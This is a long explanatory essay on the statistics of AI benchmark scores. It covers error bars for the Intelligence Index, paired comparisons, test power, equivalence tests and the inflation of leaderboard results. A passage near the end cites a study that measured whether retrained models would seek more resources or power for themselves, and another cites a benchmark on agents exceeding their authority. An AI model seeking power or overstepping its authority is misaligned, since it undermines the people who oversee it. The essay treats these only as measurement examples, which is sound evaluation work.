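Nine benchmarks may also provide fewer than nine independent checks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The similarity between two benchmarks' results was more closely associated with whether both used a language model as judge than with whether they were meant to measure the same thing. Many of the benchmarks judged by language models concern safety, so the pattern may be weaker for tests of ability. But language models do at least part of the grading for benchmarks that make up 60%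 of the Intelligence Index by weight, so a version whose style appeals to them could gain on several benchmarks at once.

No calculation based on the nine tests can show what all of them leave out. Messing calls this problem coverage error, a term from survey research. The Intelligence Index mostly tests work with English text, and Artificial Analysis tests speech and other languages separately, so a version that had improved only in speech or other languages would appear to tie with its predecessor.

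### Tasks that cannot separate two strong models

A benchmark can have far fewer tasks that help compare two leading models than its official size suggests. A task that both models always solve gives no information about which is better. Suppose that two versions always solve 80 of 100 tasks, and that five more have wrong answer keys, so both versions always fail them. If the better version solves each of the remaining 15 tasks 60% of the time and the other version solves each 40% of the time, their scores differ by three percentage points on average, and run-to-run noise alone gives that gap a standard error of 2.7 points. With 100 tasks like those 15, the same difference in ability would produce an average gap of 20 points with a standard error of 6.9, which would be clear evidence that one version is better.

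Removing the 80 easy tasks would save the cost of running them but would not make the comparison more precise, because those tasks add neither a difference between the two versions nor noise. Designers need new tasks of suitable difficulty, and sometimes they replace whole benchmarks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index dropped three tests covering general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition coding.

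Tasks that are too hard also make models difficult to tell apart if only complete success counts. When AA-Briefcase came out in June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, or about three of the 91, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. AA-Briefcase can still separate models on tasks that none of them completes, because it also gives credit for individual criteria and compares submissions in pairs.

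A task with a wrong answer key does more harm than an easy task, because a model that answers correctly gets no credit, while a weaker model gets credit if it gives the same wrong answer as the key. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and the faulty tasks can decide the ranking of models that score close to that. NIST suggests estimating each question's difficulty from the results of many models, which can help identify questions that need checking, such as those the best models fail as often as the worst.

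Keeping only hard tasks raises the share of tasks with wrong answer keys. Artificial Analysis, for example, cut CritPt from 70 problems to 40 by removing those that leading models always solved. If three of the original 70 had wrong answer keys, those three would almost certainly have remained, because models that solved them correctly would have scored zero on them. Their share of the benchmark would have risen from 4% to 7.5%. Each one would lower the index score of a model that always solves it by 0.25 points, and would hide any advantage the model had over its predecessor on that problem.

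## An error bar for the whole index

Artificial Analysis publishes 95% confidence intervals for its rankings of image and video models and for the Elo ratings in AA-Briefcase, but it reports the Intelligence Index score as a single number. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* listed the score as 61, and in October Artificial Analysis announced the version 5 totals without intervals.

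Other composite benchmarks do include error bars. *MÖVE* (2026), which tests language models for use in the German public sector, repeatedly draws new sets of tasks at random from each of its datasets, averages the scores across datasets, and takes the 95% interval from the spread of the results. It also counts how many models are statistically indistinguishable from the leader. This method requires the result for every task, but a rough error bar can be calculated from the published task counts and scores alone. The estimate below was calculated that way and was not published by Artificial Analysis.

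### Combining the component errors

If the random errors in the components are independent, the standard error of the index, in index points, is

SE(index) = 100 × √(Σ w_j² SE_j²)

Here w_j is the weight of component j and SE_j is the standard error of its score, with scores measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the index is smaller than the sum of the components' separate contributions.

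Models that do well on one component tend to do well on others, but this does not make the errors dependent. The errors would be dependent if, for example, a set of physics problems that happened to suit a model usually came with coding tasks that also suited it. There is little reason to expect that, because different teams wrote the benchmarks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also assumes independent errors when it averages attack success rates over several benchmarks, since it resamples each benchmark's prompts separately. A grader that favours one model's style on several components would produce errors in the same direction, but that is a systematic shift, not random noise.

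For each component, the calculation needs the score p, the number of tasks n, the number of repeats k, and the fraction f of the single-attempt variance that lies within tasks, which is the part due to run-to-run noise. The standard error is then

SE_j = √( (p(1 − p)/n) × (1 − f + f/k) )

The term 1 − f is task-sampling noise, and f/k is run-to-run noise. Leaving out the first term gives the error for this fixed set of tasks. The estimate uses f = 1/2, the value for the U-shaped distribution that Wang found to fit real results well.

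GPT-6 Astra's score of 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points from run-to-run noise alone and 4.7 points with task-sampling noise included. At a weight of 15%, these errors become 0.35 and 0.71 index points.

Artificial Analysis reported GPT-6 Astra's scores on three other components with version 5: 42% on FrontierCode, 64% on HLE-Diamond and 72% on CritPt. The CritPt score is for high effort, while the index total is for max. The 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA dates from September. The other scores in the table, marked with an asterisk, are assumptions chosen to stay below the best score on each component and to bring the total close to the official one. Together, the scores give a total of 56.9, compared with the official 57.

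| Component | Score used | Standard error, run-to-run noise only | Standard error, both kinds of noise | Share of variance, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 63% | 0.35 | 0.71 | 35% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 72% | 0.22 | 0.55 | 21% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42% | 0.26 | 0.53 | 19% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60%* | 0.25 | 0.49 | 17% |
| AA-Briefcase | 1650 Elo* | 0.14 | 0.19 | 3% |
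| GDP.pdf | 30%* | 0.07 | 0.18 | 2% |
| HLE-Diamond | 64% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 2% |
| AA-Omniscience | 55% accuracy, 50% non-hallucination* | 0.08 | 0.11 | 1% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 68.5% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1% |
| **Whole index** | **56.9** | **0.59** | **1.20** | |

The standard errors are in index points. The assumed scores have little effect on them, because p(1 − p) changes slowly when p is near 50%. If GPT-6 Astra's true score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 were 70% instead of 60%, that component's standard error would be only 6% smaller.

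GPT-6 Astra's index score therefore has a 95% interval of about ±1.2 points as a measure of performance on these tasks, and about ±2.3 points as a measure of performance on work of the same kinds. An interval computed from the spread of scores across ten runs of the whole index on one model would be of the first kind, because all ten runs would use the same tasks.

The gap between two models' scores includes the errors of both. If each score has a standard error of 1.20 points and the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of 1.20 × √2 = 1.7 points. Its 95% range is then about 3.3 points either way, or about 1.6 points if only run-to-run noise is counted. Both models are tested on the same tasks, so a paired comparison would usually give a narrower range than the 3.3-point figure, which treats the tasks as different.

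In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. By this standard, the index did not separate either OpenAI model from the leader, because both were within 3.3 points of it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with 50 points, was clearly behind.

### Where the error comes from

FrontierCode, CritPt and the two Terminal-Bench components have only half of the weight but cause 92% of the variance because they have few tasks. HLE-Diamond has the same weight as CritPt but 25 times as many tasks, and its standard error is less than a third as large. Terminal-Bench-Science contributes the most variance because it has few tasks and one of the highest weights.

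The designers could make the index more precise by moving weight to the larger benchmarks. Moving five percentage points from Terminal-Bench-Science to HLE-Diamond would cut the standard error of the whole index from 1.20 to 1.09. But that small reduction would hardly justify making the index depend less on whether a model can carry out research and more on whether it can answer exam questions.

AA-Briefcase adds little to the index's standard error for a component with 91 tasks, one attempt per task and a weight of 15%, because of how its Elo scores are converted. With one comparison per task, the gap between two close versions has a standard error of about 37 Elo points, or 26 for each model. That is 1.3% of the 2000-point range that Artificial Analysis uses for the conversion, so the component score has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for Terminal-Bench-Science.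 The wide range also shrinks real differences between models by the same factor, so AA-Briefcase has less effect on the total without being a more precise test of ability than the other components.

The 26-point Elo figure is the least certain number in the table. The real ratings come from many comparisons with many opponents, and tasks in the same scenario may be related. If they were as closely related as translations of one mathematics question, the standard error of the whole index would rise from 1.20 to 1.29. The published interval for a model's Elo rating can replace the 26-point guess in the formula, though that interval may not account for tasks that share a scenario.

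The error bar also differs between models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where p(1 − p) is half as large as at 63%, so its standard error on that component is about 0.49 index points instead of 0.71. The index is therefore least precise for models in the middle of the scale, where the leading models scored on most components when version 5 came out.

### If less of the variance lies within tasks

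Half is a reasonable central value for f, but the evidence varies. Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Wang showing that the variance of a model's outputs can exceed the variance from the choice of data, which would put f above one half. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points on 500 software tasks, which implies that f was at least 0.45 there.

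Other results point to a lower value. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, ran each of its main models five times and found that run-to-run noise caused less uncertainty than the choice of questions. GPT-6 Astra was very consistent on the desktop tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues gave it, and only about 7% of the variance in full completion came from differences between runs of the same task. Those runs were at low effort and on fairly easy tasks, so the figure may be higher for research problems that take hours.

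| Fraction of variance within tasks | Standard error, run-to-run noise only | Standard error, both kinds of noise | 95% range for a gap, run-to-run noise only | 95% range for a gap, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.2 | 1.4 | ±0.6 | ±4.0 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 1.3 | ±1.2 | ±3.7 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.2 | ±1.6 | ±3.3 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 1.0 | ±2.0 | ±2.9 |

The range for run-to-run noise more than triples from the top row to the bottom one, while the range for both kinds of noise falls by about a quarter because repeats reduce only the variance within tasks. A consistent model therefore gets a reproducible index score that still depends heavily on which tasks the designers chose. For claims about general ability, a gap of one or two points is within the noise in every row, so the value of f hardly affects the conclusion.

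The estimated error bar is slightly too wide because FrontierCode gives partial credit. If partial credit halved the variance of FrontierCode's scores, the standard error of the whole index would fall from 1.20 to about 1.14.

The estimate of 3.3 points is best read as the error from the limited number of tasks and repeats. The full uncertainty about which model is more capable is larger, because the estimate treats the nine benchmarks as fixed and leaves out systematic shifts from graders and settings. It also assumes that all tasks are independent, although some of FrontierCode's tasks may come from the same repository.

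### Rounding

Because of rounding, two models with the same published score may differ by almost a point, and a published one-point lead may be anywhere from just above zero to almost two points.

MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the June 2026 scores of 85 models to one decimal place. Rounding to whole numbers would give Claude Opus 4.7 (57.3) and Qwen3.7 Max (56.6) the same score of 57, although they were 0.7 points apart. It would also turn the 0.3-point difference between GPT-5.3-Codex (53.6) and Qwen3.7 Plus (53.3) into a full point.

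Rounding matters most when run-to-run noise is the only other source of error. If a model's unrounded score is equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers, rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.41 points to the gap between two models. The 95% range for that gap then grows from about 1.6 to 1.8 points when it includes only run-to-run noise, and from about 3.3 to 3.4 when it also includes error from sampling the tasks.

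With a run-to-run standard error of 0.59 points in each model's score, two models with identical chances on every task would get the same whole-number score about 43% of the time. They would be one point apart about 48% of the time and two or more points apart the remaining 9%. A reported one-point lead is slightly more likely than a tie even when the models do not differ.

Readers can recover most of the lost precision from the component scores. A total rebuilt from scores rounded to whole percentages will typically be off by about 0.1 points. AA-Briefcase is the exception, because its public rating may no longer match the frozen one in the index. Publishing the index to one decimal place would be simpler, though readers might then treat a lead of 0.3 points as meaningful.

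### The price of more precision

Artificial Analysis reports that evaluating GPT-6 Astra once on the September 2026 index (version 4.1.1) cost $3,013. About $2,100 of that was for the model's 42 million output tokens, at $50 per million. The table combines this cost with the error estimate for version 5 to show what further evaluations of each model would achieve.

| Full evaluations of each model | Cost per model | 95% range for a gap, run-to-run noise only | 95% range for a gap, both kinds of noise |
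|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,013 | ±1.6 | ±3.3 |
| 2 | $6,027 | ±1.2 | ±3.1 |
| 4 | $12,053 | ±0.8 | ±3.0 |
| 10 | $30,133 | ±0.5 | ±2.9 |

Three evaluations of each model would be enough to establish a one-point gap on these particular tasks. For other tasks of the same kinds, the uncertainty range would stay above about 2.9 points however many evaluations were run. Ten evaluations would cost an extra $27,000 per model and narrow that range by only 0.4 points.

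Version 5 is probably more expensive to run. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task rose 3.7-fold, from $1.67 on version 4.1.1 to $6.24 on version 5. If the total rose in proportion, one evaluation would cost about $11,000. This estimate is rough because Artificial Analysis uses the index weights to average the cost per task, so long tasks in highly weighted components count for more than their share of the tasks. For the same reason, multiplying $6.24 by the number of tasks does not give the total.

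The price also depends on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 per task, so running it through version 5 four times would cost less than evaluating GPT-6 Astra once. Claude Opus 5.5 would cost much more, at $10.04 per task. A tester comparing a cheap model with an expensive one on a fixed budget can repeat the cheap one more often, but the expensive model's error will then limit how precisely the tester can measure the gap.

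Repeating only the noisy components is more efficient. One evaluation on version 5 consists of 6,252 attempts, counting repeats. FrontierCode, CritPt and the two Terminal-Bench components account for 1,004 of these, or 16%, but 87% of the run-to-run variance. Doubling the repeats on these four alone would narrow the range for run-to-run noise from 1.6 to just over 1.2 points, almost as much as doubling everything. The saving in money would be proportionally smaller than the saving in attempts, because attempts on these four are long working sessions, while most of the others are single answers.

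Adding tasks helps much more than adding repeats if the aim is to measure ability at this kind of work. Suppose a tester can run 1,004 extra attempts on the same four components. Using them for more repeats would narrow the range for both kinds of noise from 3.3 to 3.1 points. Using them for 308 new tasks, with the usual number of repeats, would narrow it to 2.4. But writing new tasks also takes work, and experts curate and review every task in Terminal-Bench-Science. Narrowing the range to one point would take eleven times the current number of tasks in every component, or 770 for Terminal-Bench-Science alone.

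Error bars can be narrowed somewhat without running new tests. NIST compared three ways of calculating intervals for performance on questions like those in GPQA Diamond. The simple average gave the widest intervals, and a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates every language model's ability and every question's difficulty together, gave the narrowest. The narrower intervals are reliable only if the statistical model is approximately right, and calculating them requires each language model's marks on each question, not just its index total.

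## How to test a difference or a tie between two versions

Two versions' error bars do not settle whether the versions differ, because the test needs the error of the gap between them.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

If two 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, the scores differ significantly at the 5% level, but scores can also differ significantly when their intervals overlap.

Suppose two versions score 50 and 54 on the index, each with a standard error of 1.20 points. Their intervals overlap, running from 47.6 to 52.4 and from 51.6 to 56.4. But if the errors are independent, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 1.70 and an interval from 0.7 to 7.3, which excludes zero. The two versions' intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2.35 + 2.35 = 4.7 points. Because independent errors partly cancel, the gap's own interval excludes zero once the gap exceeds √(2.35² + 2.35²)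 = 3.3 points.

Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, gives a better rule for independent scores. When two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no true difference) is about 0.01. It rises to about 0.05 when the intervals overlap by about a quarter of one interval's full width. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a study of how ecologists compare the variety of species, found that checking narrower, 84% intervals for overlap closely matches a test at the 5% level. On the index, an 84% interval is about ±1.7 points, so two of them touch when the scores are 3.4 points apart.

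Comparing the gap between two versions' scores with the range of scores across repeated runs is less reliable. In simulations, *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) found that a rule of this kind became less sensitive as testers added runs, because the range tends to widen with each one. The smallest difference the rule could reliably detect rose from 4.65 standard deviations with three runs to 7.17 with ten. With a standard t-test, the smallest detectable difference fell from 3.51 to 1.32.

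Cumming's rule and the 84% rule both assume independent errors. Two versions of a model are usually tested on the same tasks, so their errors are correlated, and a gap much smaller than these rules require can be significant.

### Comparing task by task

If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard tasks, both versions' scores fall, but the gap between them changes less. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by subtracting the scores task by task. For versions A and B,

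Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The unpaired calculation leaves out the covariance, Cov(A, B), which is positive when the two versions tend to succeed on the same tasks. The table shows an earlier version and two possible successors on ten tasks, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
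| Earlier version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Successor X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Successor Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Both successors lead by 20 percentage points, and the unpaired standard error of that lead is 22.6 points in both cases. For a paired comparison, the tester computes the difference d_i on each task and then

SE = √(Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

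where d̄ is the average difference. Successor X has two differences of 1 and eight of 0, which gives a standard error of 13.3 points. Successor Y has three differences of 1, one of −1 and six of 0, which gives 20.0. Pairing helps a lot with X, which solves everything the earlier version solved, and only a little with Y.

Neither lead is significant. With so few tasks, the safest method is the exact form of McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks on which both versions got the same result and compares the rest with tosses of a fair coin. X differed from the earlier version on two tasks and won both, but two tosses come out the same half the time. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect the limits of their authority, notes that five or fewer disagreements cannot give a significant result at the 5% level. Even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. To show a significant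 lead, a successor would have to gain six of the ten tasks and lose none.

Terminal-Bench-Science, one component of the index, has 70 tasks. Suppose two versions each attempt every task once, and 20 tasks are solved by only one of them. The difference is statistically significant only if one version solves at least 15 of those 20. A 15 to 5 split is a gap of 14 percentage points on the benchmark, or 2.1 points on the index.

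If each version attempts a task more than once, the tester should average its attempts on that task before subtracting one version's score from the other's. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of statistical guidelines for testing software-engineering systems, points out that whole runs form pairs only if the experiment deliberately links them. Otherwise, the third run of one version has no special connection to the third run of the other. If tasks share a source, the clustered standard error applies to the differences as it does to single scores.

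### How much pairing helps in practice

Wang applied paired comparison to more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of results on individual questions. The benchmarks included HumanEval (164 programming problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), CRUXEval (a test of reasoning about code) and SWE-bench Verified. On MATH500, each model answered every question about 1,000 times, which makes it possible to separate task-sampling noise (which Wang calls "data noise") from run-to-run noise ("prediction noise"). The SWE-bench results came from the public leaderboard, which has one result per task and so shows only the total noise.

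The total noise turned out to be easy to predict. With one attempt per task, the paired standard error of the gap between two models was usually close to the standard error of one model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An unpaired comparison gives a standard error √2 times as large as a paired one. The U-shaped distribution used earlier explains why. If two models have the same chance u of solving a given task, the difference between their results has variance 2u(1 − u). Averaged over tasks with that distribution, this variance is p(1 − p), the same as for a single model.

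Wang also found that, after pairing, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. The same tasks are hard for similar models, so subtracting their scores removes much of the data noise. It doesn't remove the prediction noise, because each model's attempts vary independently. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The balance depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, prediction noise dominated at 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, though the total noise was about the same.

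Pairing and averaging therefore work best together. Wang's figures for two typical models that score about 50% on HumanEval are:

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many attempts averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one attempt | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many attempts averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference on SWE-bench Verified between two models trained from the same starting point. A paired analysis, which compares the models question by question, put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging over five consecutive stages of training raised it to 3.5. Data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, was only about a sixth of prediction noise, which comes from variation between attempts at the same question. Averaging 36 attempts per question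 would therefore cut the total standard error by three quarters.

### Do Wang's findings apply to successive versions and agents?

Successive versions of a model often share training data and methods, so they are probably at least as similar as the typical pair in Wang's data. When the two kinds of noise are equal for each model alone, data noise half as large as prediction noise in the difference between two models corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 between their success rates on individual tasks. Data noise one sixth as large corresponds to a correlation of 0.97. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore a reasonable guess for two successive versions, though a new version built from scratch could have a lower one.

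There is less evidence for agentic tasks. Leaderboard systems on SWE-bench Verified followed the rule for total noise, but with one attempt per task, that total could come either from inconsistent agents that find the same tasks hard or from consistent agents that differ more in which tasks they can do. If agents are as consistent as GPT-6 Astra was on desktop tasks, where 7% of the variance came from differences between runs, the rule implies a correlation of only about 0.54, and averaging repeated runs would do little to reduce the noise.

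According to Wang, the rule for total noise fails for models near chance on multiple-choice tests, and for systems that build on another system's answers instead of generating their own. Wang didn't correct for related tasks, and studied only benchmarks that mark answers as correct or incorrect. That excludes tests like AA-Briefcase, which compares submissions in pairs.

When models solve some tasks in a small agentic benchmark and fail others, the designers' choice of tasks matters as much as in any other benchmark. This is true even if, as some defenders of these benchmarks argue, nobody can solve a hard task by guessing. Wang agrees that a single success would be convincing if the task were a famous open problem, but the leading models solve some tasks and fail others on all four of the small coding and science components.

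### Pairing on the Intelligence Index

In the estimate for the whole index, each version's score has a variance of 1.44, of which 0.35 is run-to-run noise and 1.09 is task-sampling noise. Pairing reduces only the second part. With a correlation of 0.8 between the versions' success rates on individual tasks, the standard error of the gap is

√(2 × 0.35 + 2 × 1.09 × (1 − 0.8)) = 1.06

The 95% range for a difference therefore falls from about 3.3 to about 2.1 points either way. It would be 2.6 points with a correlation of 0.5 and 1.6 points with a perfect correlation.

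Pairing also makes repeats more worthwhile, because run-to-run noise becomes the larger part of what remains:

| Full evaluations of each version | 95% range, unpaired | 95% range, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.3 | ±2.1 |
| 2 | ±3.1 | ±1.7 |
| 4 | ±3.0 | ±1.5 |
| 10 | ±2.9 | ±1.4 |

Four evaluations would barely improve an unpaired comparison, but they would narrow the paired range by more than a quarter.

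Pairing requires both versions' scores on every task, which outsiders rarely have. Published component scores are averages, which aren't enough to calculate the covariance. A reader who has only these averages can either assume a correlation and state that assumption, or use the wider unpaired range. Artificial Analysis could solve this problem without revealing private tasks by publishing the standard error of the difference between each new version's score and its predecessor's.

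The assumed correlation is between the versions' true chances of success. Run-to-run noise makes the correlation in actual results lower. With three repeats per task, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.6. Putting 0.6 into the formula above would count that noise twice.

### The smallest difference a test can detect

A range of ±2.1 points does not mean that a test will usually detect a true difference of 2.1 points. If that is the true difference, the observed gap will fall below 2.1 half the time. The minimum detectable difference is the true difference that a test would find significant with a stated probability, called its power, which is usually 80%. Miller gives the formula

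δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n)

Here ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the versions' true chances of success, σ_A² and σ_B² are their run-to-run variances for a single attempt, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of repeats. The square root is the paired standard error, so the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 standard errors. Kaplan uses the same rule and notes that 90% power requires a difference 1.16 times as large.

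Miller applies the formula to a benchmark of 198 questions on which each model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. (The paper uses ω² = 1/9, but its assumptions give 1/12, which the figures here use.) Raising the number of repeats from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 percentage points. Without run-to-run noise, detecting a difference of three points would take about 730 questions.

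When each version is evaluated once on the index, the minimum detectable difference is 4.8 points for an unpaired test and 3.0 for a paired one. A test can still detect smaller differences, though it misses them more often, so this minimum is not a significance threshold, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) stresses. A paired test would detect a true two-point difference 47% of the time and a one-point difference 16% of the time. When it did detect a one-point improvement, the observed gap would be at least 2.1 points, so significant results from a weak test tend to exaggerate progress.

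Many published rankings fall short of this standard. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the size of several benchmarks with the size needed for 80% power. An early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard was too small for 11 of 40 pairwise rankings. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions, was too small for four of the nine adjacent pairs among its top ten models, so even thousands of tasks can be too few to separate two versions with close scores.

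### Testing for equivalence

To show that two tied versions really are close, a tester needs an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common method, known as two one-sided tests:

1. Before looking at the results, choose a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Measure the gap d between the versions and its standard error.
3. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of −m or lower. At the 5% level, (d + m)/SE must be at least 1.645.
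4. Test whether they rule out a true difference of +m or higher. For this, (m − d)/SE must also be at least 1.645.

If both tests succeed, the tester can call the versions equivalent within m. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided at the 5% level.

Suppose the observed difference on the index is exactly zero, with the paired standard error of 1.06. For a margin of 2 points, both ratios are 2/1.06 = 1.89, so the test shows equivalence. For a margin of 1 point, both are 0.94, so the test does not show equivalence. The 90% interval runs from −1.7 to 1.7, so the tie rules out differences larger than 1.7 points but not smaller ones. Without pairing, the interval would be ±2.8 points, so even an exact tie would not show equivalence within 2 points.

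Equivalence and significance are separate questions, so a comparison can end in four ways. The table uses a margin of 2 points.

| Observed gap | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | −2.1 to 2.1 | −1.7 to 1.7 | Equivalent |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.9 to 5.1 | 1.3 to 4.7 | Different |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Different, but by too little to matter |
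| 1 | 1.06 | −1.1 to 3.1 | −0.7 to 2.7 | Undetermined |

The last outcome will be common. With a standard error of 1.06, the test shows equivalence within 2 points only if the observed gap is below 0.26 points. Two versions with identical true scores would pass only 19% of the time. Ten evaluations of each version would raise that to about 76%. Published scores are rounded, so a published tie is not enough to establish equivalence within 2 points, even with pairing. A tester needs the unrounded scores.

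### Who should set the margin

In medicine, the margin often comes from a regulator or from patients. Tomek and colleagues describe the rule for generic drugs, which requires the 90% interval for the ratio of the generic's measured level to the original's to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, where patients report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal" at a difference of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, so researchers can treat smaller differences as unimportant.

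No comparable figure exists for an index point. Lakens suggests setting the margin to the smallest effect the study can reliably detect when theory and practice offer no guide. That is a poor choice for comparing models because a less precise test gets a wider margin. On the index, the margin would be about 3 points, wide enough to include the gap between first and third place in October 2026.

The buyer is in a better position to choose the margin, because it depends on the consequences of a mistake. A company that pays more for the newer version could run both on a sample of its own work and find out how many extra successes would cover the higher price, which would give it a margin in units it understands. A buyer may also need only one side of the test. One who wants to keep the cheaper version has to rule out that the expensive one is much better, not that it is worse.

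Two versions can also fall within a margin set on the total score while differing widely on individual components. A laboratory that mainly wants help with research should therefore set its margin on Terminal-Bench-Science, even though the test will be less precise there.

Developers and testing companies can also set a margin, but they should publish it before the results. A developer benefits from a wide margin when defending a cheap model and from a narrow one when promoting an expensive model.

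### A worked precedent

Kaplan's October 2026 study of whether retraining changes a model's behaviour began with a null test. Each of 40 set-ups of two small models answered the same questions twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models, so the true difference was zero. For questions about whether the model would seek more resources or power for itself, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected from a 5% error rate.

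Kaplan then checked that the test could detect real changes, since a finding of no difference is informative only if the test would have detected one. Kaplan retrained one model on medical advice, a known share of which was harmful. When the model answered without reasoning first, its behaviour shifted by 5 percentage points with 25% harmful advice, 15 points with 50%, and 43 points with 100%.

The October study didn't fix its equivalence margins before the measurements, although the study whose method it adapts did. That earlier study, Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested ways of making a model cheaper to run. Another language model rated the answers on a seven-point scale, and Kaplan chose a margin of 0.3 points in advance. Storing the model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 16 changed the average rating by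 +0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.12. The whole interval was within the margin, so the compressed model was equivalent to the original. At 3 bits, the rating fell by 0.70 points, a clear loss.

That study also found a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter. One method should in theory leave answer quality unchanged, but on one of the two models the rating fell by 0.14 points (interval −0.27 to −0.01), well within the margin. Kaplan could not determine the cause.

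Artificial Analysis could test its index the same way. As a null test, it could evaluate one version twice and compare the results as if they came from two versions. It could then compare two effort settings with a known difference as the positive control.

Equivalence holds only for the settings tested. In the October study, a model retrained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 percentage points of the one trained only on correct advice when both reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, the same two models were 30 points apart. Similarly, two versions that tie at max effort may differ at low effort.

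### Many comparisons at once

If two identical versions are compared on all nine components, and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. A claim such as "the new version ties overall but is better at physics" therefore needs a stricter test if someone singled out physics only after seeing the results.

Holm's method keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The tester sorts the nine p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/9 = 0.0056, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) combines this method with an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points, both fixed before the main runs. A claim that two versions are equivalent on every component needs no such correction, because all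 nine tests must succeed, which rarely happens when the components are small.

Several weak results can also add up to a strong one. Wang suggests dividing each benchmark's gap by its standard error to get a z-score, and then combining the z-scores:

z = Σw_i z_i / √(Σw_i²)

If a new version is one standard error ahead on each of nine components, no single lead is significant. With equal weights, the combined z-score is 9/3 = 3, which is strong evidence of improvement. The index total would be about 2.5 standard errors ahead, because most of its error comes from four components. The combined z-score measures only the strength of the evidence, and even a tiny gap can have a high z-score on a benchmark with thousands of tasks, so the tester should also report the gap in index points.

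### Reporting the best of several results

The highest of several noisy benchmark scores is too high on average, as with LMArena's private variants. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this inflation on leaderboards. Two systems shared the lead on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, a score inflated by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

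Xu and colleagues estimate how much luck contributes to the top score by repeatedly drawing a smaller random set of tasks from the benchmark and finding the leader on each set. The leader usually scores higher on the small set than on the full benchmark. They average this excess and scale it down to allow for the smaller number of tasks. Using the same resampling, they also found that 13 of the 173 systems belonged in the leading group, with no clear order among them.

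*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that reported scores were consistently too high when researchers tuned a model's set-up on a benchmark and reported the winning configuration. Adding a confidence interval did not remove the bias, because the interval was centred on the same inflated score.

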